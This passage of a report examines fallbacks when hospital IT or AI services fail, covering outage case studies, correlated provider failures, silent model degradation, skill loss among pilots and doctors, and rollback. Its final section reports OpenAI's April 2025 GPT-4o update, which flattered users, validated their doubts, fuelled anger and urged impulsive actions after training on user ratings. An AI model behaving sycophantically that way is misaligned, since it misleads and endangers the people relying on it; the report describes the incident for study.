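| Extra staff | A full team: doctor, nurse and enrolled nurse | One junior doctor, daytime | One doctor for triage, daytime |
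| Median stay, normal | 3 h 56 min | 3 h 34 min | 2 h 47 min |
| Median stay, system down | 4 h 15 min | 4 h 50 min | 2 h 51 min |
| Patients per bed, normal and down | 0.42 and 0.48 | 0.71 and 1.59 | 0.45 and 0.47 |
| Staff ratings of high workload, normal and down | 28.5% and 38.4% | Not collected | 22.9% and 41.0% |

Patients arrived at about the usual rate everywhere. Norrköping, which had no substitute for the list, had more than twice as many patients per bed as normal, and its staff were too busy to fill in the workload questionnaires. Motala kept its patients moving with a whiteboard, though this took extra effort from its staff.

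Three departments are too few to prove that the whiteboard made the difference, and the researchers say they cannot establish the cause. Norrköping was the most crowded of the three before anything failed, and Motala is small enough for staff to see most of the department at a glance. Still, a whiteboard is so cheap that a hospital need not wait for better proof before using one.

Clinical staff had asked for a full-scale test of the new version before the update, but their managers refused, citing a lack of resources. Wretborn and colleagues think such a test would most likely have prevented the breakdown. A county that had run the test might not have needed any of the fallbacks that week, though it would still have needed them for a failure that no test could reveal.

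### Eleven hours, five days, four weeks

Three more recent outages are documented only in press coverage and official statements, but they show how the work changes as an outage gets longer.

On 22 July 2026 staff at Waikato Hospital in New Zealand, and at smaller hospitals in the same district, lost their clinical systems for more than eleven hours. The data centre was running normally, but both the main connection to it and the standby failed. Staff used pen and paper, kept emergency care open and postponed non-urgent appointments (McBeth, 2026, *Waikato IT outage leaves hospital staff using pen and paper*). A union blamed cuts of more than 1,000 IT jobs. Health New Zealand, which runs the hospitals, said there was no evidence for that and was still investigating why both connections had failed. Paper suits an outage of this length because most of the postponed work can wait until the next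 day.

The outage at Community Health Systems, an American chain of 72 hospitals, lasted five days. It began on 23 April 2025, when engineers from the software company Oracle deleted storage that a key database needed, according to NBC Miami's *Oracle engineers caused dayslong software outage at U.S. hospitals*. That report cites a trade publication's count of 45 affected hospitals. The chain told Fierce Healthcare, in *After accidental deletion brought down EHRs, CHS says hospitals' downtime nearly over*, that 39 were affected and that they had kept services going with "no material impact". It gave no figures for waiting times, errors or deaths, so the hospitals may well have coped, but the company's statement is not enough to confirm it.

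Monadnock Community Hospital in rural New Hampshire has had the longest outage of the three. It first detected network problems on 8 November 2026, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026). The telephones came back after about a week. The hospital kept its emergency department open to people who arrived on their own and continued minor procedures such as endoscopy. It cancelled outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments and some major surgery (McLaughlin, 2026, *'Cyber incident' at root of hospital systems outage*). It hoped to restore services by 30 November but missed that date. By 2 December it had brought back only some smaller programs and would not give a new date (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital enters fourth week of outage caused by cyber incident*).

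A New Hampshire hospital affected by a cyber incident has been diverting ambulances since 9 November. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports that Cheshire Medical Center has in turn asked ambulance crews to take non-critical patients to other hospitals when safe. Postponing a scan is a nuisance in the first week, but by the fourth it may mean a late diagnosis. By then the hospital has closed part of its service and is using paper to run only the rest.

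### Does practice help?

Almost everybody who studies these outages recommends drills, and Scantlebury and colleagues suggest that hospitals deliberately take services down to test their plans. But none of the studies here compares hospitals or wards that had drilled with ones that had not.

The evidence on drills is indirect. A pharmacist who took part in the AMC PSO work tried the back-up computer and found that the pharmacy had no permission to open laboratory results, which was easy to fix that day but would have been serious in an outage. At King's, however, earlier end-to-end tests of the plan had missed many of the problems that emerged during the real eight-hour outage. Larsen's hospital had drilled its laboratory to some extent but had never run a comprehensive drill in its emergency department, and the emergency department's normal ordering was partly what overloaded the laboratory.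 Drilling one department at a time would not reveal that kind of problem.

Before a planned 90-minute shutdown of its information system in August 2023, staff at Severance Hospital in Seoul ran mock drills with a substitute prescribing tool. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2024), who built the tool on a separate Microsoft platform, report in *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* that the average order took under 19 minutes from prescription to completion during the shutdown. But the hospital had scheduled it for 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and doctors issued only 22 prescriptions.

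In the survey afterwards, 11 of the 93 staff who replied thought they could always manage prescriptions by hand, 74 thought they could with written guidelines beside them, and 8 thought they could not do it at all. Staff may have overestimated their abilities, but good printed guidelines seem to make up for much of the missing practice.

The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham, the group that includes Massachusetts General. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, its preparedness chief, Paul Biddinger, said that perhaps half the workforce had never really worked on paper. The group has since added small boxes to its paper records that prompt for the drug, dose, concentration and time. Runners carry written results, because technicians could not telephone thousands of them a day. Staff are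 trained on computers in each clinical area that regularly save essential records and standard sets of orders to their own disks. To prevent failures, the group also tests and schedules software changes more strictly. Nobody has published a measurement of whether any of these changes helps.

Biddinger had also sat on the task force behind the 2017 AMC PSO guidance, which called for yearly training in paper documentation. If half the staff in the hospitals that helped write that advice were still unfamiliar with working on paper seven years later, the obstacle is probably finding time for the training.

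Hospitals could cheaply get better evidence from the maintenance shutdowns they already have several times a year. A hospital group with many wards could drill half of them in working on paper before a shutdown, then compare how long urgent tests took in the drilled and undrilled wards.

### What a working fallback needs, and what it costs

Staff are the hardest resource to supply because the shortage is of specialists. A hospital can use office workers as runners, but AMC PSO warns that licensing rules limit the use of outsiders in the pharmacy. Few nurses remember working on paper, and at the hospitals Larsen studied, these older nurses had to support younger colleagues while caring for their own patients. It helps to have an agreement with an outside laboratory and to settle in advance on a short list of tests that doctors may order during an outage.

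Supplies are cheap but easy to neglect. Someone has to replace the labels and pens, withdraw old forms, and keep printed drug references and chemotherapy protocols up to date.

The fallback must also be independent of what failed. Paper is the most independent option, though also the slowest. Waikato's standby connection failed along with the main one. One hospital in the AMC PSO guidance lost its records and communications when a power line melted under a concrete floor, and its managers ran the response through a text-messaging service hosted elsewhere. Seoul's prescribing tool also did not depend on the hospital's own servers, but it would be useless if staff had no working devices or connection.

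None of these sources gives a yearly cost. Jo and colleagues say only that full duplicate systems can be prohibitively expensive for small hospitals, and that they built their own tool on licences the hospital already held. As a rough estimate, giving 2,000 clinical staff two hours of practice a year at £30 an hour would cost £120,000. At the same rate, typing everything back in after one eleven-hour outage would cost about £1,000, using AMC PSO's upper estimate for pharmacy and laboratory. On these guesses, practice is by far the largest item in the budget, but nobody has measured its benefit.

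## What happens when the AI itself goes down or goes quietly wrong?

When a hospital loses its records, doctors can still judge what a patient needs, but without some of the facts. An AI outage often does the reverse, leaving the information intact but removing the judgement. If a clinic's tool for sorting referral letters stops, the clinic still has all the letters. The loss is mild if somebody has the time and skill to sort them, but serious if the tool replaced that person two years ago.

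Applying the American death rates to AI tools would therefore be a mistake, because the worst ransomware attacks took away scans, test results and drug checks together, while an AI tool may fail alone and leave the records available. Some of the hospital evidence still applies. The measured deaths were among people already partway through their care, and an organisation probably copes better if it cuts its workload early and has a simple substitute ready, as Motala did with its whiteboard.

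The American hospitals that were attacked had more staff per patient than usual, so they are a poor guide to staffing when an AI fails. An organisation that has replaced employees with AI will be short of staff on the day the AI stops, and its customers may keep coming.

Many organisations rent AI from the same few companies, so they can all lose their tools at the same time. An AI tool can also go wrong without stopping, and then people may not know to switch to the fallback.

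### Three services on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. The times here are in UTC and come from the public status pages where the companies log faults.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
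|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation. Copies of OpenAI's log differ on the start time. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) has the first notice at 14:43, while Pulsetic's page of the same title (2026) has it at 14:58.

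Based on these times, all three companies had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Many users lost service for less time than that, because the failures were partial and some requests still went through. OpenAI applied a first fix at 15:17. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, all but two Claude models had recovered by 15:25.

Other services mostly kept working. Google reported no outage of its Gemini model, but *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites a sharp rise in complaints and failed requests there between about 14:45 and 15:15. Users of Perplexity, an AI search service, reported no problems, according to Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose networks carry much of the internet's traffic, showed no broad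 failure.

There is one documented link between two of the three. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI's parent company, for $1.25 billion a month according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The Memphis outage is therefore a plausible cause of Claude's errors, but Anthropic had not said whether it was. In the logs, Claude's errors start seven minutes before Grok's, but this is weak evidence either way because companies often estimate these times afterwards.

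ITPro mentions a theory among users on X that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and a routing error is a different explanation, though a sudden rush of traffic can expose an existing fault. CircleID and Xinhua both concluded that no public information established a common cause.

The effect on organisations is harder to trace. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a log kept by Duke University's IT office, has its first notice about OpenAI at 15:11 and its first mention of Claude at 15:29. By then Claude had been failing for two hours and most of its models were working again. An organisation that relied on such notices to trigger its fallback would have started it too late. The log does not record what staff or students did in the meantime.

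OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the loss of access itself as the harm. The Slovenian magazine Monitor remarked in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. None of this coverage follows a clinic, bank or public service through the outage. Accurx's account of its 95 minutes without Scribe in April is far more useful, but it covers only one product and contains no measurements of patients. There is too little evidence to tell whether AI outages have so far done little harm or whether organisations have not published what happened.

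### Counting the bad days

The best-known count of AI disruptions comes from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the analysis. Ookla took American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

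The 51 are service-days, so a date on which two services fail counts twice. Four services over 90 days make 360 service-days, so about one in seven had a failure. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

Claude's figure probably exaggerates how much its reliability fell. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when its user base was growing quickly. Those months with few reports lower its median for the whole period, so an ordinary bad day in 2026, with many more users to report problems, could easily exceed ten times the median. The measure also counts every day above the threshold equally. ChatGPT's roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025 count as one day, the same as a much smaller disruption elsewhere.

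The three services other than Claude still went from at most 6 bad days to 12, which is much closer to a doubling than to the eightfold increase in the headline numbers. ChatGPT's typical day improved, with fewer reports in April 2026 than a year earlier.

### When the backup fails too

A second AI provider is the obvious fallback for the first. Its value depends heavily on whether the two fail for separate reasons.

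Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. This is somewhat pessimistic but of the right order, since Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptime as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. An organisation with one such provider would be without it for about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If it had two providers that failed independently, both would be down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 0.9 hours a year.

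Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from common-cause failures, which stop both providers at once, such as an outage at a cloud company they both use. These failures take up 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours. Each provider is down for another 0.9% of the year because of independent faults, and those periods overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 × 8,760 hours, or about 0.7 hours. The organisation is without both for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long as before.

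The second provider is still worth buying because it removes nearly 90% of the downtime. A third provider exposed to the same shared fault would remove only about another 40 minutes a year. A fallback that isn't exposed to that fault, such as trained staff with access to the letters, could cover nearly all of the remaining 9.5 hours.

In June 2025, as Tauschek recounts, Google copied a policy update with blank fields across its cloud within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several products, including one that runs AI models, because they kept data in storage that relied on Google. A customer who had bought from both companies to guard against outages would have lost services from both. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat.

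The overlap on 3 September could be more evidence of hidden links, or it could be chance. On the uptime figures above, independent failures would take ChatGPT and Claude down together for about 11 minutes a year on average, and that morning they overlapped for about an hour and a half. But outages come in long blocks, so two independent services would have no overlap in most years and a long one occasionally. One 93-minute overlap every eight years gives the same average. Demand for all these services probably also peaks in the same working hours, which would make their failures coincide more often even without shared equipment.

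Customers can also spread an outage from one AI provider to another. Tauschek points out that when one provider fails, software that automatically switches to another and keeps resending failed requests can overload the remaining service just as everyone needs it. Limiting repeated requests and queuing work that can wait would reduce this risk.

An organisation with a second contract still has to prepare for the switch, because the backup model may respond differently to the same instructions or return answers in a format that the organisation's other software can't read. Tauschek advises testing the backup on real work beforehand and keeping its accounts and capacity active. Long tasks need more care, because an AI agent that fails halfway may leave some changes made and others not.

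### Answering on time and getting it wrong

Unlike an outage, a silent failure produces no error message. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores loan applications. The lender starts to serve a new kind of customer, and the applicants gradually become less like the people in the model's training data. The model still scores every application on time, and every measure of availability looks healthy, but its estimates of who will repay get steadily worse.

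A good fallback does little here, because avoiding almost any of the extra bad loans depends on noticing the problem sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new customers whom the model gives a 5% chance of default actually default 8% of the time. If the lender makes 1,000 such loans a month, each month's lending contains 30 more defaults than it expected, or about one a day. Borrowers may take months to miss a payment. If the lender notices after six months, it has already made about 180 extra bad loans. A fallback that took over in a minute instead of a day would have avoided about one of them.

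Rollback would not help this lender, because the model has not changed. Older written rules might not help either, if people wrote them for the old customers. Wrong refusals are even harder to find, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Shelby's example is hypothetical, but Claude has had a similar failure. In August and early September 2025, users complained of worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs that intermittently degraded the answers. A clinic or bank that only rents a model can see far less of how it is working than Anthropic, which runs these models itself.

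Shelby proposes that organisations watch for wrong answers as well as missing ones, and decide in advance what level of error is unacceptable. This would extend the impact tolerance, the greatest disruption to a service that an organisation has decided it can bear. British financial regulators already require firms to set impact tolerances, which firms usually express as a length of time. For an AI tool, the tolerance could also be an error rate. If the tool exceeded that rate, work would move to the fallback even though the tool was still running.

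An organisation can measure the error rate with a canary set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers that it runs through the tool regularly. The set has to be fairly large. Twenty old referral letters are enough to show that a restored tool is working at all, but if its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the clinic should expect only one extra mistake in twenty, which could easily be luck. With 200 letters it should expect ten extra mistakes, about three times the normal variation between batches.

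A canary set would show that a provider had changed its model, but it would miss the problem in Shelby's example, because its old cases come from old customers, whom the model still scores correctly. To catch that problem, the lender has to compare new applications with those the model learned from and raise an alarm when incomes, ages or loan sizes have shifted. Such a shift does not prove that the scores are wrong, so somebody then has to check a sample by hand. Comparing predicted defaults with actual ones is the most direct test but also the slowest.

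If the threshold for any of these alarms is too tight, staff will keep taking over work from a tool that is working properly, and they may stop believing the alarm. Shelby concedes that monitoring is considerably harder for a model that a firm reaches over the internet, because the provider may change the version without notice. Tauschek recommends that customers run their own tests on the exact models they use, without waiting for the provider's status page. Such tests would have helped at Duke, and they cost little to run on a tool that answers short questions.

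### Which tools need a fallback most?

No organisation can give every tool this much attention, so Shelby uses a grid of criticality and substitutability to sort them into four tiers. Criticality is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI failed. On the other axis, a tool is substitutable if the organisation could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if people or a simple rules program could do the work at a reduced level, and irreducible if nothing could take its place.

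| Tier | Place of the AI tool | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with nothing to replace it | Assurances from the provider, a plan for leaving it, the board's attention, and work to create a substitute |
| 2 | Critical, but people, rules or another provider could take over | A tolerance for running without the AI, and regular practice at doing so |
| 3 | Not critical, with nothing to replace it | Monitoring, in case an important service comes to depend on it |
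| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

A bank that replaces its rules program for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, and then scraps the rules, is in Tier 1. Keeping the old rules up to date would move it to Tier 2, but the bank would have to maintain a program it hopes never to use. Shelby also recommends adding up everything that depends on one provider. A chatbot, an office assistant and a document reader may each be unimportant, but they could all fail together if one company supplies the model behind them.

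The proposal is most useful on fallbacks that exist only in writing. Shelby says a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their safeguard, but Shelby accepts it only where the people are in post, still know how to do the work and practise it often enough. Suppose an AI assistant answers 900 of a company's 1,000 daily queries and the company keeps enough staff for the other 100. If its plan is for the contact centre to take over in an outage, nine callers in ten would get no answer. The company may have reached that point through a series of sensible staff cuts, without anyone deciding to give up the fallback.

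This fits what happened in hospitals, which had plans but whose staff had often never worked on paper. People could lose practice in the same way at skills they hand over to AI. Still, Shelby's paper is a proposal with stylised examples, and it has no data on whether firms that use the grid lose less when their AI fails. Sorting tools into tiers is also a matter of judgement, so two managers could place the same tool differently. Shelby suggests a numerical score as future work.

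Tier 2 also combines two kinds of fallback that can perform very differently. A firm that used ChatGPT would belong there whether its backup was Claude or trained staff. At 15:00 on 3 September, a firm with trained staff could have kept working, while one with Claude as its backup might have found both providers returning errors.

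## Can people still do the work after years of relying on AI?

If an AI company has an outage, a clinic can fall back on its own staff only if enough of them can still do the work. Suppose four people sorted a clinic's referral letters before it bought an AI tool. Two years later, the clinic has cut two of the posts. One of the remaining sorters joined after the tool arrived and never learned to sort by hand. The other is out of practice and sorts at half her old speed. Without the tool, the clinic can now sort only an eighth as many letters as it could before.

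A refresher course for the experienced sorter would raise that to a quarter, and also training the newcomer would raise it to a half. Training can't raise it further, because the other two people have gone. Most of the research is about skills that fade, some is about skills that people never learn, and almost none is about jobs that employers cut.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After years of watching, an operator who once adjusted the process in a few smooth moves may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. The operator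 also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so the task is harder than the one they used to do every day.

People also recall best the knowledge they use often. Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors could not be expected to have the same skills.

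Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. If so, preventing failures can weaken recovery. In the availability formula, a longer time between failures would come with a longer repair time.

This is an argument rather than a measured result, and its strength depends on how quickly skills fade and how quickly people have to take over. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a clinic sorting letters has hours.

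### What pilots lost and kept

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, they had to follow a route using radio beacons and charts, and only one did so without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon, so their difficulty was keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

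The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and fed the pilots false instrument readings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned height. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on flight computers, so the study shows what they could not do in 2014 but not how much skill they had lost. The co-pilot in the simulator also had instructions not to offer advice, and a co-pilot on a real flight would probably have caught some of the errors.

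Later work suggests that hand-flying skill fades too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so automation is not the only cause.

The work that organisations hand to AI, such as judging cases and spotting what looks odd, is more like navigation than hand-flying. If the pilots are a guide, people lose this kind of skill more easily than manual skills.

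### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it.

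In the three months before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that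 the researchers did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier results had been partly luck.

The doctors' results with the tool on also raise doubts about the skill-loss explanation. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below their old rate without it. They may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that there were fewer adenomas to find.

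A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill in colonoscopy after doctors stopped using an AI tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the tool. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was about the same as the first.

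The result is reassuring, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Polish study measured doctors who worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off after the tool has gone. In an outage, people lose a tool they were using the day before, so the Polish conditions are closer to the start of an outage and the Norwegian ones to its later weeks.

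### Learning with AI, then working without it

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of a changing winter, but they are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave American adults a series of fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

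That gap was too large, because the rules for excluding weak participants had removed more of them from the group without AI. In a repeat with a test beforehand, the gap was smaller: people who had used AI solved 71%, and those who hadn't solved 77%. The gap was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

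The AI users had probably missed some practice or become used to not trying, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions. Either could also happen at work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, one recruiter said of reading CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Another was practising without ChatGPT in case she lost access to her account.

The effect on learning matters more for new staff. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor that guided students through the work largely removed the harm. The same paper cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin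 in which programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 Argentine adults solve a business problem with or without AI, then answer questions about it unaided. The AI users did no worse on the questions than those who had worked without AI, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just solved, and someone who understands an answer that AI helped to write might still be unable to produce the next one alone.

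None of these experiments lasted for years or took place in a workforce that an employer had reduced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised trial among Alibaba's customer service staff, leaves long-run skill loss to future research. The nearest thing to evidence on lost jobs is *From Producing to Validating* (2026), which argues, without measurements, that freelancers learn through paid work and lose that training when clients give the work to AI. The pilots and doctors all still had their jobs, so an organisation that has replaced its staff should expect a weaker fallback than their results suggest.

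### Is the skill worth keeping?

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn to other things. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot, and think it harmful only if an institution fails to keep the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or misleading. Calculators are a good example because a replacement is always available, but autopilot is a less reassuring one after Casner's results.

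People whose skills have declined may also be good enough for a short time. Taking the Polish fall in adenoma detection at face value, a unit that examines 20 patients a day would miss adenomas in about one extra patient on a day without AI, and it could postpone that day's examinations instead. Over 15 working days without AI, it would miss them in about 18 extra patients, and postponing all the examinations would be much harder.

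Practice without the AI also has a drawback, because doctors find fewer adenomas without it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a unit does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off for one shift in twenty, it would do about 100 examinations without AI. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in eight fewer patients a year.

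If this practice prevents the whole six-point loss and the AI is down for five working days a year, or 40 examinations, the practice saves 2.4 patients, less than a third of the number it loses. The AI would have to be down for about 17 working days a year for the practice to save as many patients as it loses.

That calculation probably overstates how many detections are lost to practice. The AI's advantage in trials often shrinks in ordinary use. At Zhou's own hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with such a tool and 41.8% without, so practising without it there would not have reduced detection. Skills also matter while the AI is running, because a doctor who still searches carefully can catch what it misses. If practice raised detection by just half a point in the other 1,900 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 9.5 more patients, enough to make up for the detections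 lost to practice even if the AI never failed.

It is unclear whether one shift in twenty without AI is enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, occasional practice would not have prevented it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. No study has compared different amounts of practice.

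The cost of AI-free shifts is easier to calculate for work where AI mainly saves time. Suppose a clerk handles 40 letters a shift, at two minutes each with AI and six without. The same letters take an extra 160 minutes in an AI-free shift. Twelve such shifts a year add 32 hours of work, which costs £960 at £30 an hour.

### Testing a human fallback

Organisations can only prove that staff can still do the work by taking the AI away for planned periods and measuring the results. A manager's belief that staff could cope is weak evidence, and so is a training record. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI off. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, suggest regular unaided tasks for less experienced workers, to show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill.

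A clinic could turn off its referral tool for one morning a month and have only the staff on the rota handle the usual number of letters. It would decide in advance how many hours an urgent letter may wait and how many urgent letters staff may miss. Afterwards, it would run the same letters through the tool and have a doctor settle any disagreements. This tests speed, knowledge and staffing together, whereas testing one skilled employee would not show the effect of job cuts. The clinic should also measure performance before it adopts the tool, because otherwise it will not know how much ability its staff have lost.

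By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall like the Polish one takes about 800 examinations in each period. The colonoscopy unit with 100 AI-free examinations a year would need eight years to reach that number, so it would have to pool results with other units or test its doctors on recorded cases with known answers.

Staff also need to be able to do badly in a test without being penalised. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the reasons that manual skills are eroding. A receptionist who expects a reprimand for a slow morning has a similar reason to leave the AI on.

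## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

Trained staff can keep a service going when an AI tool fails, but they also have to deal with whatever it did before they took over. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to update patients' contact details and send appointment reminders. After a faulty software update, the agent overwrites 300 phone numbers and emails 40 people the wrong appointment date by lunchtime.

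The clinic can roll the agent back to last week's version, which prevents more mistakes, and roll the phone numbers back to last night's backup. It can't roll back the emails, so it can only make up for them by sending corrections, phoning the people who don't reply and finding new slots for anyone who misses an appointment.

The three problems need separate repairs, because rolling back the agent does not restore the phone numbers, and restoring the phone numbers does not help the patient who turns up on the wrong day.

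### Withdrawing a flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new faults.

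Most users therefore had the faulty model for about four days. Noticing the fault sooner would have helped more than rolling back faster, since spotting it on Friday would have saved about three of those days, while an instant rollback on Monday would have saved one.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before launch. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the problem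 to too much attention to short-term feedback.

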